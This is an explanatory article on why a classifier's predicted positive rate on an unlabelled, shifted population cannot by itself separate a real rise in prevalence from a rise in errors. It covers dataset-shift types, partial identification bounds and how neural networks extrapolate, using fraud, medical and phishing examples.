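# Interpreting a classifier's predicted base rate on an unlabelled population far from its training data

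## What a classifier's predicted positive rate measures

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two groups, positive and negative, after training on examples that people have already sorted. Banks use classifiers to find fraudulent card payments, hospitals to find scans that may show a disease, and social networks to find fake accounts. People usually build a classifier to decide about single cases, but it also gives the share of a whole population that it marks as positive. This share is the flag rate, also called the predicted positive rate or the predicted base rate.

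A classifier's flag rate, the share of cases it labels positive, can differ from the prevalence, or base rate, which is the share that really are positive. The two can be compared on the source population, which supplied the labelled examples. If the flag rate is much higher on an unlabelled target population, positives may be more common there, or the classifier may make more mistakes there. The increase alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

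### From a score to a flag

Most classifiers compute a score for each case and flag the case if its score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. Stripe's documentation page *Risk setting and risk controls* describes an example from online payments. Stripe's fraud tool scores each card payment from 0 to 99 for the likelihood of fraud, and the merchant picks a setting, from "Maximize protection" to "Maximize revenue", that determines how high a score must be before the tool blocks the payment. Two merchants with identical customers can therefore have quite different flag rates because one worries more about fraud. Stripe also offers a control that blocks more payments while it detects an attack and goes back to normal afterwards. So anyone puzzled by a jump in the flag rate should first check whether the threshold moved. A jump at a fixed threshold is harder to explain.

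With the threshold fixed, every case falls into one of four cells. Take an invented bank that holds 100,000 labelled card payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent:

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 990 | 1,790 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 98,010 | 98,210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Five quantities come out of this table.

- **Prevalence**, written π, is the share of all payments that are fraudulent: 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%.
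- **Flag rate**, written r, is the share of all payments that the classifier flags: 1,790 out of 100,000, or 1.79%.
- **True positive rate**, written t, is the share of real frauds that the classifier flags: 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Medicine calls it sensitivity, and machine learning often calls it recall.
- **False positive rate**, written f, is the share of genuine payments that the classifier flags by mistake: 990 out of 99,000, or 1%. It equals one minus what medicine calls specificity.
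- **Precision** is the share of flagged payments that really are fraudulent: 800 out of 1,790, or about 45%.

The two error rates, t and f, each use a single column of the table, so adding more frauds would not change them as long as the new frauds resembled the old ones. Precision uses a row, which mixes frauds with genuine payments, so it depends heavily on how common fraud is. Lucas and Jurgovsky (2020), in *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*, give this as the reason precision looks so poor in their field, where genuine payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones.

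Among real card payments in Europe, legitimate payments outnumber fraudulent ones by far more than in the invented bank, where the 1% prevalence was chosen to keep the numbers readable. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, about 17 million of the 111 billion payments made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area were fraudulent, or 0.015%. At that prevalence, a classifier with the same two error rates would flag 1.01% of payments, and only about one flag in 84 would be a fraud. Prevalence would be 67 times lower than in the invented bank, but the flag rate would fall by less than half.

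### The flag-rate equation

That odd behaviour follows from one line of arithmetic. Every flagged case is either a real positive or a real negative. Real positives make up a share π of the population, and the classifier flags a share t of them, so flagged positives make up tπ of the whole. Real negatives make up the remaining 1 − π, and the classifier flags a share f of those, which gives f(1 − π). Adding the two:

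r = tπ + f(1 − π)

For the invented bank, the predicted positive rate is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.008 + 0.0099 = 0.0179, the 1.79% in the table. More than half of the flagged payments are genuine.

The equation is an instance of the law of total probability and requires no assumption about how the classifier works. It holds in any population, provided that t and f are the classifier's error rates *in that population*. The rates measured on the bank's labelled payments are those of the source population, and they may not carry over to another.

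If t and f do carry over, the flag rate is a straight line in π, rising from f when there are no positives to t when every case is positive. A population without any fraud would therefore still have a flag rate of 1%. The line's slope is less than 1, so the flag rate is too high below one particular prevalence and too low above it. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) makes the general point that any fixed, unadjusted classifier predicts one prevalence perfectly. For the invented bank that prevalence is 4.76%, where the number of frauds the classifier misses equals the number of genuine payments it wrongly flags.

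Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests. Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give an example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test in an East African survey, 12 tested positive, a flag rate of 5.3%. A separate validation study put the test's true positive rate at 94.1% and its false positive rate at 3.1%. Most people would call that test accurate, but at those rates around seven of the 12 positives would be false, and the estimated prevalence is 2.4%, about half the flag rate. This estimate is itself uncertain, because the false positive rate is based on just 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

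Estimating the share of each class in a population is called quantification, and using a classifier's predicted positive rate as the estimate is called "classify and count". In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) trained classifiers to separate favourable from unfavourable Amazon reviews, then varied the share of favourable reviews in the test samples while keeping the two kinds of review otherwise the same. Classify and count missed the true share by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the training and test shares matched, and by about 17 when they differed by 50 points.

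### Three explanations for one jump

Now the bank applies its classifier, with the same threshold, to a new population, say payments by customers of a foreign bank it has just bought. Nobody has investigated these payments, so they have no labels. The classifier flags 12% of them, compared with 1.79% at home.

The classifier may work exactly as well as before, with t still 80% and f still 1%. Prevalence is then the only unknown in the flag-rate equation, and solving for it (the correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed) gives 13.9%, about fourteen times the prevalence at home. This is slightly higher than the flag rate because, at this prevalence, there are more missed frauds than false positives.

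The predicted positive rate would be the same if fraud prevalence among the new customers were still 1% but the false positive rate had risen from 1% to 11.3%. This could happen if the foreign customers shop at hours, in places or for amounts that were unusual among domestic customers, and the classifier has learned to treat unusual transactions as suspicious.

Or both have changed. A prevalence of 5% together with a false positive rate of 8.4% also gives 12%. For 100,000 of the new payments, with the true positive rate held at 80% throughout, the three explanations come out like this:

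| Explanation | Prevalence | False positive rate | Frauds flagged | Genuine payments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates unchanged | 13.9% | 1% | 11,139 | 861 | 93% |
| Prevalence unchanged | 1% | 11.3% | 800 | 11,200 | 6.7% |
| Both changed | 5% | 8.4% | 4,000 | 8,000 | 33% |

Each row has the same 12,000 flags, but the rows have very different consequences for a bank that blocks every flagged payment. If the error rates are unchanged, the bank stops 11,139 frauds and turns away 861 honest customers. If the prevalence is unchanged, it turns away 11,200 honest customers to stop 800 frauds, which is no more fraud per 100,000 payments than it was already catching at home.

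### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

Choosing between the rows requires some idea of how the two populations differ. Researchers usually describe such differences with three terms, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues brought together in a single taxonomy in 2012. Studies as recent as *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) still rely on it. In the definitions, X is everything the classifier can observe about a case, and Y is whether the case is really positive.

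**Label shift**, also called prior probability shift, means that the prevalence changes while positives and negatives each look as they did before. Formally, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a gang might get hold of ten times as many stolen card numbers and spend with them just as it did before. There are more frauds, but each looks like those in the training data, so the classifier still catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments. The 13.9% in the table is right under label shift. As González and colleagues explain, if P(X|Y) is unchanged, a fixed classifier must flag the same share of positives and the same share of negatives as before.

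Label shift leaves a classifier's error rates unchanged, but it changes what the scores mean. Suppose a pattern of payment is 99 times as common among frauds as among genuine payments. When 1% of payments are fraudulent, a payment with that pattern has a 50% chance of being fraud. When 13.9% are fraudulent, the chance is 94%, so a score that meant "50% likely to be fraud" in the training population no longer means that.

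Under **covariate shift**, the mix of cases changes, but any given kind of case is positive as often as before, so P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the EBA and ECB found fraud in 0.068% of remote card payments in Europe, mostly online purchases, and in only 0.003% of card payments made in person. Remote payments are about 18% of the total. If a bank's customers made 60% of their payments remotely and both fraud rates stayed the same, its prevalence would be 0.042%, nearly three times the overall figure, although neither kind of payment would have become riskier. Covariate shift can also leave prevalence unchanged, if the kinds of payment that become more common are about as risky as those they replace.

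**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same kind of case is positive more or less often than before. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) mentions fraudsters who heavily attack a product once it becomes popular. A purchase of that product is then more likely to be fraudulent than a purchase last year that was identical in every recorded detail. Concept shift can also come from a change of definition. If a bank starts to count payments that customers were tricked into making as fraud, the prevalence of fraud rises immediately, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. González and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest case for estimating prevalence, because the model has not learned the new relationship between cases and labels.

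These types are idealised, and authors do not always use the names in the same way. Under the strict definition of label shift, P(Y|X) changes too, as the 50% and 94% show. A change in prevalence is not necessarily label shift. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports tests on a fraud data set whose fraud rate varied between periods. Two checks, both of which relied on labels, found no concept shift. The model's performance did not drop significantly, and a second classifier, trained to tell old payments from new ones, did no better when it was also given the fraud labels. The paper describes the changing fraud rate as label shift, but if each kind of payment stayed as risky as before, covariate shift is the better name.

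*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) examines 46,564 labelled Bitcoin transactions in which the illicit share fell from 11.6% to 0.3% late in the test period. Maganti calls this a textbook case of prior probability shift, but the results described don't fit pure label shift. Under pure label shift, a classifier with a fixed threshold should keep the same true positive rate and lose precision, because there are fewer real positives and about as many false ones. Maganti instead describes recall dropping while precision held up. Maganti also notes that the transactions as a whole looked much the same throughout, but this is weak support for label shift, since a group that makes up 0.3% of the data could change completely with little effect on the whole. More likely, the remaining illicit transactions also looked different from the earlier ones, though with as few as three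 of them in one time step it is hard to be sure.

Any of the three shifts can make positives more common in the target population, in which case there is a real difference behind the jump. The jump is an artefact to the extent that it comes from a change in the model's errors, meaning that t or f differs between the source and target populations. Pure label shift produces no artefact. Covariate shift and concept shift usually change what the positives or the negatives look like to the classifier, so they tend to move the error rates whether or not they move the prevalence. A real difference and an artefact can therefore easily occur together, as in the mixed row of the table. Raising the prevalence from 1% to 5% at the old error rates would have lifted the flag rate from 1.79% to 4.95%. The other seven points, up to 12%, are extra false flags on genuine payments.

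## Why unlabelled data alone cannot explain a jump

The flag-rate equation, r = tπ + f(1 − π), has three unknowns in a new population: the prevalence π, the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f. Unlabelled data give only r, which is not enough to determine all three. The bank's three explanations for its 12% flag rate are therefore three of infinitely many that fit. In the extreme case, the classifier cannot tell fraudulent payments from genuine ones among the new customers and flags 12% of each. The flag rate is then 12% whatever share of payments is fraudulent.

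Assuming that the classifier flags frauds at least as often as genuine payments does not narrow the range of possible prevalences, even though no bank would keep a classifier that did worse. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study how to estimate prevalence when a large language model (LLM) does the classifying and nobody knows the true labels. They prove that assumptions that only order t and f still allow every prevalence from 0% to 100%. Requiring t to be strictly greater than f hardly helps. For example, a classifier that flags 12.1% of frauds and 11.9% of genuine payments has a flag rate of 12% if half of all payments are fraudulent, and other small gaps fit other prevalences.

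The bank knows the amount, time, shop and country of every new payment, as well as how many its classifier flags.

### Two worlds with the same payments

If the bank had unlimited labelled payments from home and unlimited unlabelled payments from abroad, which it can get without investigating anyone new, it would know exactly how common each kind of payment is in both populations and how often each kind is fraudulent at home. It still would not know how often each kind is fraudulent abroad, which is P(Y|X) in the target population.

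A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) concluded that, for classifiers in general, accuracy on a target population is identifiable from labelled source data and unlabelled target data only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y|X) in the target population.

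If only one P(Y|X) is possible, we can calculate the classifier's accuracy by finding how often it is wrong on each kind of payment and averaging over the new mix. The proof of the converse uses two worlds, A and B.

1. Suppose that two different versions of P(Y|X) both fit everything the bank knows. Worlds A and B then contain the same new payments and the same labelled payments at home, but some kinds of new payment are fraudulent more often in one world than in the other.
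2. Build a classifier that marks a kind of payment as genuine if it is more often fraudulent in A, and as fraudulent if it is more often fraudulent in B.
3. On every kind of payment where the worlds differ, this classifier is wrong more often in A. Its overall error rate is therefore higher in A.
4. Any method for estimating the error rate has the same data to work with in both worlds, so it gives the same answer in both. In at least one of them the answer is wrong.

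Two of the bank's explanations can serve as the worlds. In A, the error rates are unchanged and the prevalence is 13.9%, so 93% of flagged payments and 3.2% of the others are fraudulent. In B, the prevalence is still 1%, and 6.7% of flagged payments and 0.2% of the others are fraudulent. For simplicity, the example has only two kinds of payment, flagged and unflagged. Both kinds are more often fraudulent in A, so the classifier from step 2 marks everything as genuine. It is wrong exactly on the frauds, so its error rate equals the prevalence, which is 13.9% in A and 1% in B. The bank's real classifier also has different error rates in the two worlds, 3.6% in A and 11.4% in B.

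The proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the two worlds, so it does not show that every classifier's accuracy is unknowable. Some kinds of payment could be riskier in A and others riskier in B, and these differences could cancel for a particular classifier's accuracy or for the prevalence. But without a restriction on the shift, the bank has no reason to expect them to cancel.

Knowing that the shift is either label shift or covariate shift, the two simplest types, is still not enough to explain the jump. Garg and colleagues give an example with one measurement per case, in which negatives follow one bell curve and positives another, and measurements in the target population follow a mixture of the same two curves in different proportions. This fits label shift with a new prevalence, but it fits covariate shift equally well, with the old P(Y|X) applied to a new distribution of measurements.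 They show that every classifier has a different error rate under the two types of shift, so a method that estimates the error rate correctly under one must get it wrong under the other.

On the bank's figures, label shift gives a prevalence of 13.9%, while covariate shift, with the flag as the only covariate, gives about 5.5%. The second figure assumes that flagged payments are fraudulent as often abroad as at home (44.7%), and likewise for unflagged ones (0.2%), so the prevalence is 0.12 × 44.7% + 0.88 × 0.2%.

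Labels can change even when the inputs do not. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which random errors corrupt the labels while the mix of inputs stays the same. A bank whose flag rate stayed at 1.79% could not conclude from that alone that its fraud rate was unchanged.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, extend the two-worlds argument to classifiers that return a list of plausible labels, called a prediction set, instead of a single label. For a payment, the list might be "genuine" alone, or "genuine or fraud". A class-conditional guarantee requires the lists to contain the right label for, say, 90% of frauds and, separately, 90% of genuine payments. Always listing both labels would meet this guarantee but be useless, so what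 matters is how short the lists can be.

Following their construction, suppose 10% of the bank's new payments are of an odd kind that looks little like the frauds at home, and that frauds of familiar kinds make up another 1% of payments. If every odd payment is fraudulent, 11% of all payments are frauds, and covering 90% of them means listing "fraud" on at least 9.9% of payments. At most 1% can come from the familiar frauds, so the method has to list "fraud" on 89% of the odd payments. If none of the odd payments are fraudulent, the unlabelled data would be the same, so the method would produce the same lists and needlessly include "fraud" for nearly 9% of all payments. Han and colleagues point out that more unlabelled cases do not help, because they only describe the mix of inputs more precisely.

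### What limits on the error rates buy

In practice, an analyst at the bank would probably know something about t and f but not their exact values. The analyst might be willing to say that the classifier wrongly flags between 1% and 10% of genuine payments abroad and catches between 50% and 90% of frauds. Solving the flag-rate equation for the prevalence gives π = (r − f)/(t − f). When r is between f and t, as it is here, π falls if either t or f rises. The prevalence is therefore at least (12 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 2.5%, using the highest values of t and f, and at most (12 − 1)/(50 − 1) = 22.4%, using the lowest. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data and the assumptions together give a range instead of a single value.

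| Assumption about the new population | Prevalences that fit a 12% flag rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| t is at least as high as f | 0% to 100% |
| t is at least 50% | 0% to 24% |
| f is at most 10% | 2.2% to 100% |
| f is 1% to 10%, t is 50% to 90% | 2.5% to 22.4% |
| f is 1% to 5%, t is 70% to 85% | 8.8% to 15.9% |
| f is 1%, t is 80%, as at home | 13.9% |

If the true positive rate t is at least t_min, the prevalence is at most r/t_min, where r is the share of the population flagged. If the false positive rate f is at most f_max, the prevalence is at least (r − f_max)/(1 − f_max). Chen and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no flag, these are the tightest possible bounds without further assumptions.

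The bank mostly wants to know whether fraud is more common among the new customers than the 1% it is used to. The range from 2.5% to 22.4% lies entirely above 1%, but only because the analyst capped the false positive rate f at 10%. With a cap of 11.2%, a prevalence of 1% would also fit the data. So the conclusion that fraud is more common depends on a difference of little more than one percentage point in a rate that nobody has measured abroad.

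Narrower ranges need stronger assumptions, which are harder to believe. Econometricians call this the Law of Decreasing Credibility, and according to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they recommend trying assumptions of different strengths to find an acceptable balance between narrow ranges and believable assumptions.

Chen and colleagues calculate such ranges for 1,000 texts, 65.0% of which experts had judged toxic. OpenAI's GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the texts, its GPT-4 Turbo 48.3%, and Anthropic's Claude-2 only 27.2%. GPT-4 caught 79.5% of the toxic texts and correctly passed 87.1% of the others. Treating those two figures as minimums gives a prevalence between 49.7% and 70.7%. This range contains the experts' 65.0% but is 21 points wide, and adding the other two models did not narrow it. Traditional methods for combining raters usually assume that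 raters make mistakes independently, but Chen and colleagues reject this assumption for LLMs, which share training data. They could measure the minimums because they had labels for the texts, whereas the bank has to rely on judgement to set them.

The choice of which quantities to limit also matters. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used incomplete and imperfect testing to bound the share of people infected. They assumed, among other things, that between 60% and 90% of negative results were correct. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objected that this share depends on how common the infection is, so limits on it partly decide the answer in advance. With those limits, no test results could bring the upper bound on prevalence below 40%. Stoye instead assumed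 that the tests detect between 70% and 95% of infections, a range that comes from medical studies and doesn't directly restrict prevalence.

Stoye's objection applies equally to precision. If the bank assumed that at least 45% of its flags abroad were real frauds, as at home, it would also be assuming a prevalence there of at least 5.4%.

### Why more data does not narrow the range

Two kinds of uncertainty apply here. Sampling uncertainty comes from seeing only some of the cases, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Identification uncertainty would remain even with infinitely many cases. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the formal distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1949 and adds that only better data, not more data, can ease an identification problem.

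Suppose the bank keeps the analyst's limits, 1% to 10% for f and 50% to 90% for t, and collects more and more unlabelled payments, 12% of which the classifier flags each time:

| New payments | 95% confidence interval for the flag rate | Range for the prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0% to 14.0% | 0% to 26.6% |
| 100,000 | 11.8% to 12.2% | 2.2% to 22.9% |
| 10,000,000 | 11.98% to 12.02% | 2.5% to 22.5% |

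The confidence interval becomes a hundred times narrower between the top row and the bottom one, but the range for the prevalence shrinks by only about a quarter and then stops shrinking. Without any limits on t and f, even that reduction disappears. Chen and colleagues consider methods that always return an interval, and whose intervals contain the true prevalence at least 95% of the time, whatever the truth is. They prove that any such method must return the whole range from 0% to 100% in at least 90% of samples, however large the samples are.

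An interval that ignores identification uncertainty gets less reliable with more data. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulation of medical trials. A trial measures how well a treatment works for its participants, and researchers want to know how well it would work for a target population for which they have only background characteristics. The bank is in a similar position, but it is missing fraud labels instead of outcomes. The usual method reweights the trial participants to match the target population, and assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics respond the same way in both groups.

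In the simulation that assumption was false, because an unrecorded trait affected the response and differed between the groups. With 200 trial participants, the usual confidence interval contained the true effect about half the time. With 5,000, it did so less than 10% of the time, because it had narrowed around the wrong value. The target sample stayed at 5,000 people throughout, so only the number of labelled cases from the wrong population increased, and that did not help either.

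Asiaee and colleagues propose wider intervals, which allow the probability of any outcome to differ between similar people in the two groups by up to a chosen factor. In one comparison with a factor of 2, their interval always contained the true effect but was about three and a half times as wide as the usual one. They also suggest reporting the smallest factor that would overturn the conclusion. For the bank, the equivalent figure is the 11.2% false positive rate at which the rise in fraud could disappear.

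Large surveys have had a similar problem. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared survey estimates of COVID-19 vaccination with official counts. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high, with a tiny margin of error. A polling firm's panel of about 1,000 people, recruited through a random sample of postal addresses, was about 4 points off. The Facebook survey's error came from who answered, not from missing labels, but more answers from the same kind of people would not have fixed it. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people.

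### Restrictions that make the answer identifiable

The impossibility proofs allow the labels in the target population to be almost anything, and a fair objection is that real shifts are not worst cases. Criminals abroad want much the same things as criminals at home, so a classifier that works in one country is unlikely to be useless in another.

Garg and colleagues show that a classifier's accuracy is identifiable without target labels under label shift, or under covariate shift with overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target population also occurs in the labelled data. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that the error rate is also identifiable if label shift holds separately within each group of people. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) gives a similar result for covariate shift, even when source labels exist only for cases that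 someone selected. But covariate shift is not always enough. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues in which covariate shift holds and the inputs in the two populations are similar by a standard measure, yet a classifier adapted to the target population can still be wrong more than half the time.

Experiments on real shifts give mixed results. Han and colleagues used source labels to set a separate threshold for each class, aiming to cover 90% of the cases in every class. In a task of recognising human actions, when the people performing them changed, coverage of the worst class was 77%, compared with 70% for a single shared threshold. When the recordings came from a different data set, overall coverage was about 50% and the worst class had almost none with either method. When the shift was from sketches to photographs, per-class thresholds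 raised coverage of the worst class from 46% to 62%, but the average list grew from about 5 labels to 14. Han and colleagues note that they could not have predicted from the source thresholds which of these outcomes to expect. Garg and colleagues' method for predicting accuracy without labels also did well on many real shifts, but they acknowledge that it must fail on others.

Unlabelled data can only partly test whether a particular restriction holds. Covariate shift with overlap permits any new mix of familiar cases, so no unlabelled data set made up of familiar cases can contradict it. Asiaee and colleagues make the same point about the corresponding assumption in medical trials. Label shift is easier to refute, because it implies that the new payments are a blend of the old frauds and the old genuine payments. If they are not, label shift is false, but it may still be false even if they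 are, as in the example with the two bell curves.

Several things can also change at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research on estimating performance without labels makes strong assumptions about where the change comes from, and it addresses cases where the population changes and the data also develop faults. For instance, the foreign bank might record payment times in a different time zone, so that ordinary afternoon purchases appear to happen in the middle of the night. The false positive rate could then jump even if the new customers shopped exactly like the old ones. Before the bank quotes 13.9% as the prevalence, it needs evidence from outside the unlabelled data that the classifier scores genuine payments abroad much as it does those at home.

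## How classifiers behave far from their training data

Researchers call cases unlike the training data out-of-distribution. How a classifier labels them depends on its threshold, the mix of cases in its training set, the type of model and the quality of the new data. Any of these could raise the bank's false positive rate f to 11.3%, which would be enough to explain the 12% flag rate without any rise in fraud.

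### Strict thresholds amplify small shifts

Suppose the scores of genuine payments at home follow a bell curve. To flag 1% of them, the classifier needs a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If genuine payments abroad score one standard deviation higher on average, the same threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above their average, and f is 9.2%. A shift of about 1.1 standard deviations gives the full 11.3%. That shift is modest, since roughly one in eight genuine payments at home scores as high as the average one abroad would.

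The stricter the threshold, the larger the relative effect of the same shift:

| False positive rate at home | After a shift of one standard deviation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.9% | 3.9 times |
| 1% | 9.2% | 9.2 times |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 18 times |
| 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 times |

Fraud is rare, so banks need strict thresholds to keep false alarms from greatly outnumbering real ones, and changes in the scores affect strict thresholds most. Even with the same average score as at home, genuine payments abroad would also give an f of about 11% if their scores were spread 1.9 times as widely.

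Phishing filters, which look for emails that trick people into giving away passwords or money, can flag far more legitimate mail when it is newer than their training data. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary classifiers on old public collections of phishing and legitimate mail, and set each threshold to flag 1% of the legitimate mail. On a collection from 2025, the same classifiers flagged 20% to 23% of legitimate messages.

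The classifiers still scored a randomly chosen phishing email from the new collection above a randomly chosen legitimate one about 98% of the time. But the scores of legitimate mail had moved up relative to the threshold, and even a threshold above every legitimate message in the old validation data flagged at least 8.9% of the new legitimate messages. As the bell curve predicts, the classifiers exceeded stricter limits on false positives by larger factors. Depending on where the old legitimate mail came from, the better of the two main classifiers exceeded a 1% limit by a factor of 9 to 72, and the strictest limits that the data allowed, 0.28% to 0.43%, by a factor of 15 to 151.

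To find the cause of the false flags, Hakim and colleagues also ran a test in which legitimate mail came from the same source throughout and only the phishing changed, from human-written to LLM-written. No classifier flagged more than 1.2% of legitimate mail in this test. So the false flags came from a change in the negatives, which is the explanation in the second row of the bank's table.

A distant population does not always raise f. When Hakim and colleagues trained on the 2025 mail and tested on the older collections, no method went over its limit on average. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) give a general reason in *When to Trust a PFN*. They prove that, where there is overlap, a shift changes a classifier's accuracy only by making the cases it gets wrong more or less common. Two equally large shifts can therefore have opposite effects if one moves cases into the region where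 the classifier makes mistakes and the other moves them out.

A shift of this kind changes the distribution of flagged scores. Suppose that fraud scores at home also follow a bell curve, as wide as the curve for genuine payments and centred 3.2 standard deviations higher, which gives the true positive rate of 80%. If fraud had really risen to 13.9%, about 49% of flagged payments would score within one standard deviation above the threshold, because many frauds score well above it. If genuine payments had shifted instead, the figure would be about 85%, because the false flags come from the upper tail of the genuine curve, which extends only a little past the threshold. Fraud teams often monitor scores for such changes, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that this monitoring misses criminals who design their transactions to get ordinary scores.

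### Many networks fall back on the training mix

In the bell-curve example, every score moves by the same amount, but neural networks (models built from many layers of simple calculations) often give nearly the same score to all unfamiliar inputs.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained networks on eight data sets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023; published at ICLR 2024). They tested each network on altered or unfamiliar data, such as photographs with added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. They measured how unfamiliar the new data were by training a simpler model to distinguish them from the training data. This model scored 0.5 if it could not tell the two apart and 1 if it always could.

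The networks' predictions moved closer to a single constant as the data became less familiar. For an ordinary classifier, this constant is the mix of labels in the training set, which is also the best prediction possible without looking at the input. The pattern held across network designs and three training objectives. The Amazon reviews test is weaker than the other seven because Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified, and a network's scores tend to be less extreme on its mistakes.

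Kang and colleagues explain the drift as follows:

1. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases.
2. After training, the weights respond strongly to a fairly small set of patterns that are common in the training data.
3. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so the result of the multiplication is smaller than usual. The shrinkage builds up from layer to layer.
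4. In the last layers little is left of the input, and the output depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every case.
5. The biases alone produce something close to the training mix.

They measured the shrinkage and the role of the biases in networks trained on handwritten digits and on small photographs, and found the same pattern in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They also proved a version of the result for a simplified type of network. They do not claim to know when the drift will occur, and they found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool a network, which gave predictions further from the constant than ordinary images did.

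For the bank, what matters is the training mix. Developers often balance a fraud data set by discarding most of the genuine payments, so that half of what remains is fraud. A network trained on such a set would drift towards a score of 50% on payments it cannot recognise, while a network trained on the original data would drift towards 1%. What happens to the flag rate then depends on which side of the threshold that default score falls:

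| Fraud in the training set | Default score | Threshold | Unrecognisable payments that the classifier flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | None |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Some share, decided by tiny differences |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | All |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | None |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | None |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | All |

The second row is the most likely to mislead, since 50% is the usual threshold in textbooks and software. If scores scattered evenly around 50%, the classifier would flag half of the unrecognisable payments. The flag rate would then rise from 1.79% to 12% if about 21% of the new payments were unrecognisable and the classifier handled the rest as it handles payments from the population it was trained on.

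Training on a balanced set is not a mistake in itself. If the bank corrected the scores for the real prevalence of 1%, a score of 50% from the balanced network would become 1%. With the threshold also moved from 50% to 1%, the classifier would flag the same payments as before. The flag rate depends only on where the default score falls relative to the threshold.

Thresholds well above the default are also common, and at those thresholds the drift lowers the flag rate. In the first, fourth and fifth rows, the classifier would flag no unrecognisable payment, even a fraudulent one, so a real rise in fraud among unfamiliar customers could go unnoticed. Averaging the scores to estimate prevalence would be no safer than counting flags. On a wholly unrecognisable population, the average would be near 50% for one network and near 1% for the other, whatever the true share of fraud.

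When a payment classifier is applied far from its training data, its scores can cluster around the share of positives in the training set, with few near 0% or 100%. On payments like those in its training data, most scores are close to zero.

### Other models extrapolate differently

Kang and colleagues limit their claim to networks with many inputs, such as the thousands of pixels in an image. Fraud data usually come as a table with far fewer columns, and some of these, such as the amount, have no upper limit. On such data a network can instead give extreme scores.

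Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this overconfidence occurs in networks that use ReLU, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its output is a straight-line function of the input. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters one region and stays there. For almost every starting input, the network's raw score for one class then grows faster than its scores for the others, so the probability it gives to that class approaches 100%, whatever the right label is.

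Suppose that no payment in the bank's training data exceeded €2,000, and that in the last region the log-odds of fraud (the logarithm of the odds) rise by 1 for each extra €1,000. If a €2,000 payment scores 12%, an otherwise identical €5,000 payment would score 73% and a €10,000 payment 99.8%. Nothing in the training data supports the last two figures. If the log-odds fell instead, the same large payments would all score near zero, and the classifier would miss any fraud among them.

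Hein and colleagues tested the theorem with images of random noise. They multiplied each image by an increasing factor until the network gave some class a probability of at least 99.9%. The median factor was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the data set. A training method they designed to keep probabilities low on noise raised the factor for most data sets, but did not remove the problem.

They also tested inputs that were merely unfamiliar, and the results fell between the two extremes. A network trained on ten kinds of object, such as cars and birds, gave its top class an average probability of 95% on new pictures of those objects. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, the average was 80%. That is lower, as Kang and colleagues would expect, but still far above 10%, which would mean equal probabilities for all ten classes.

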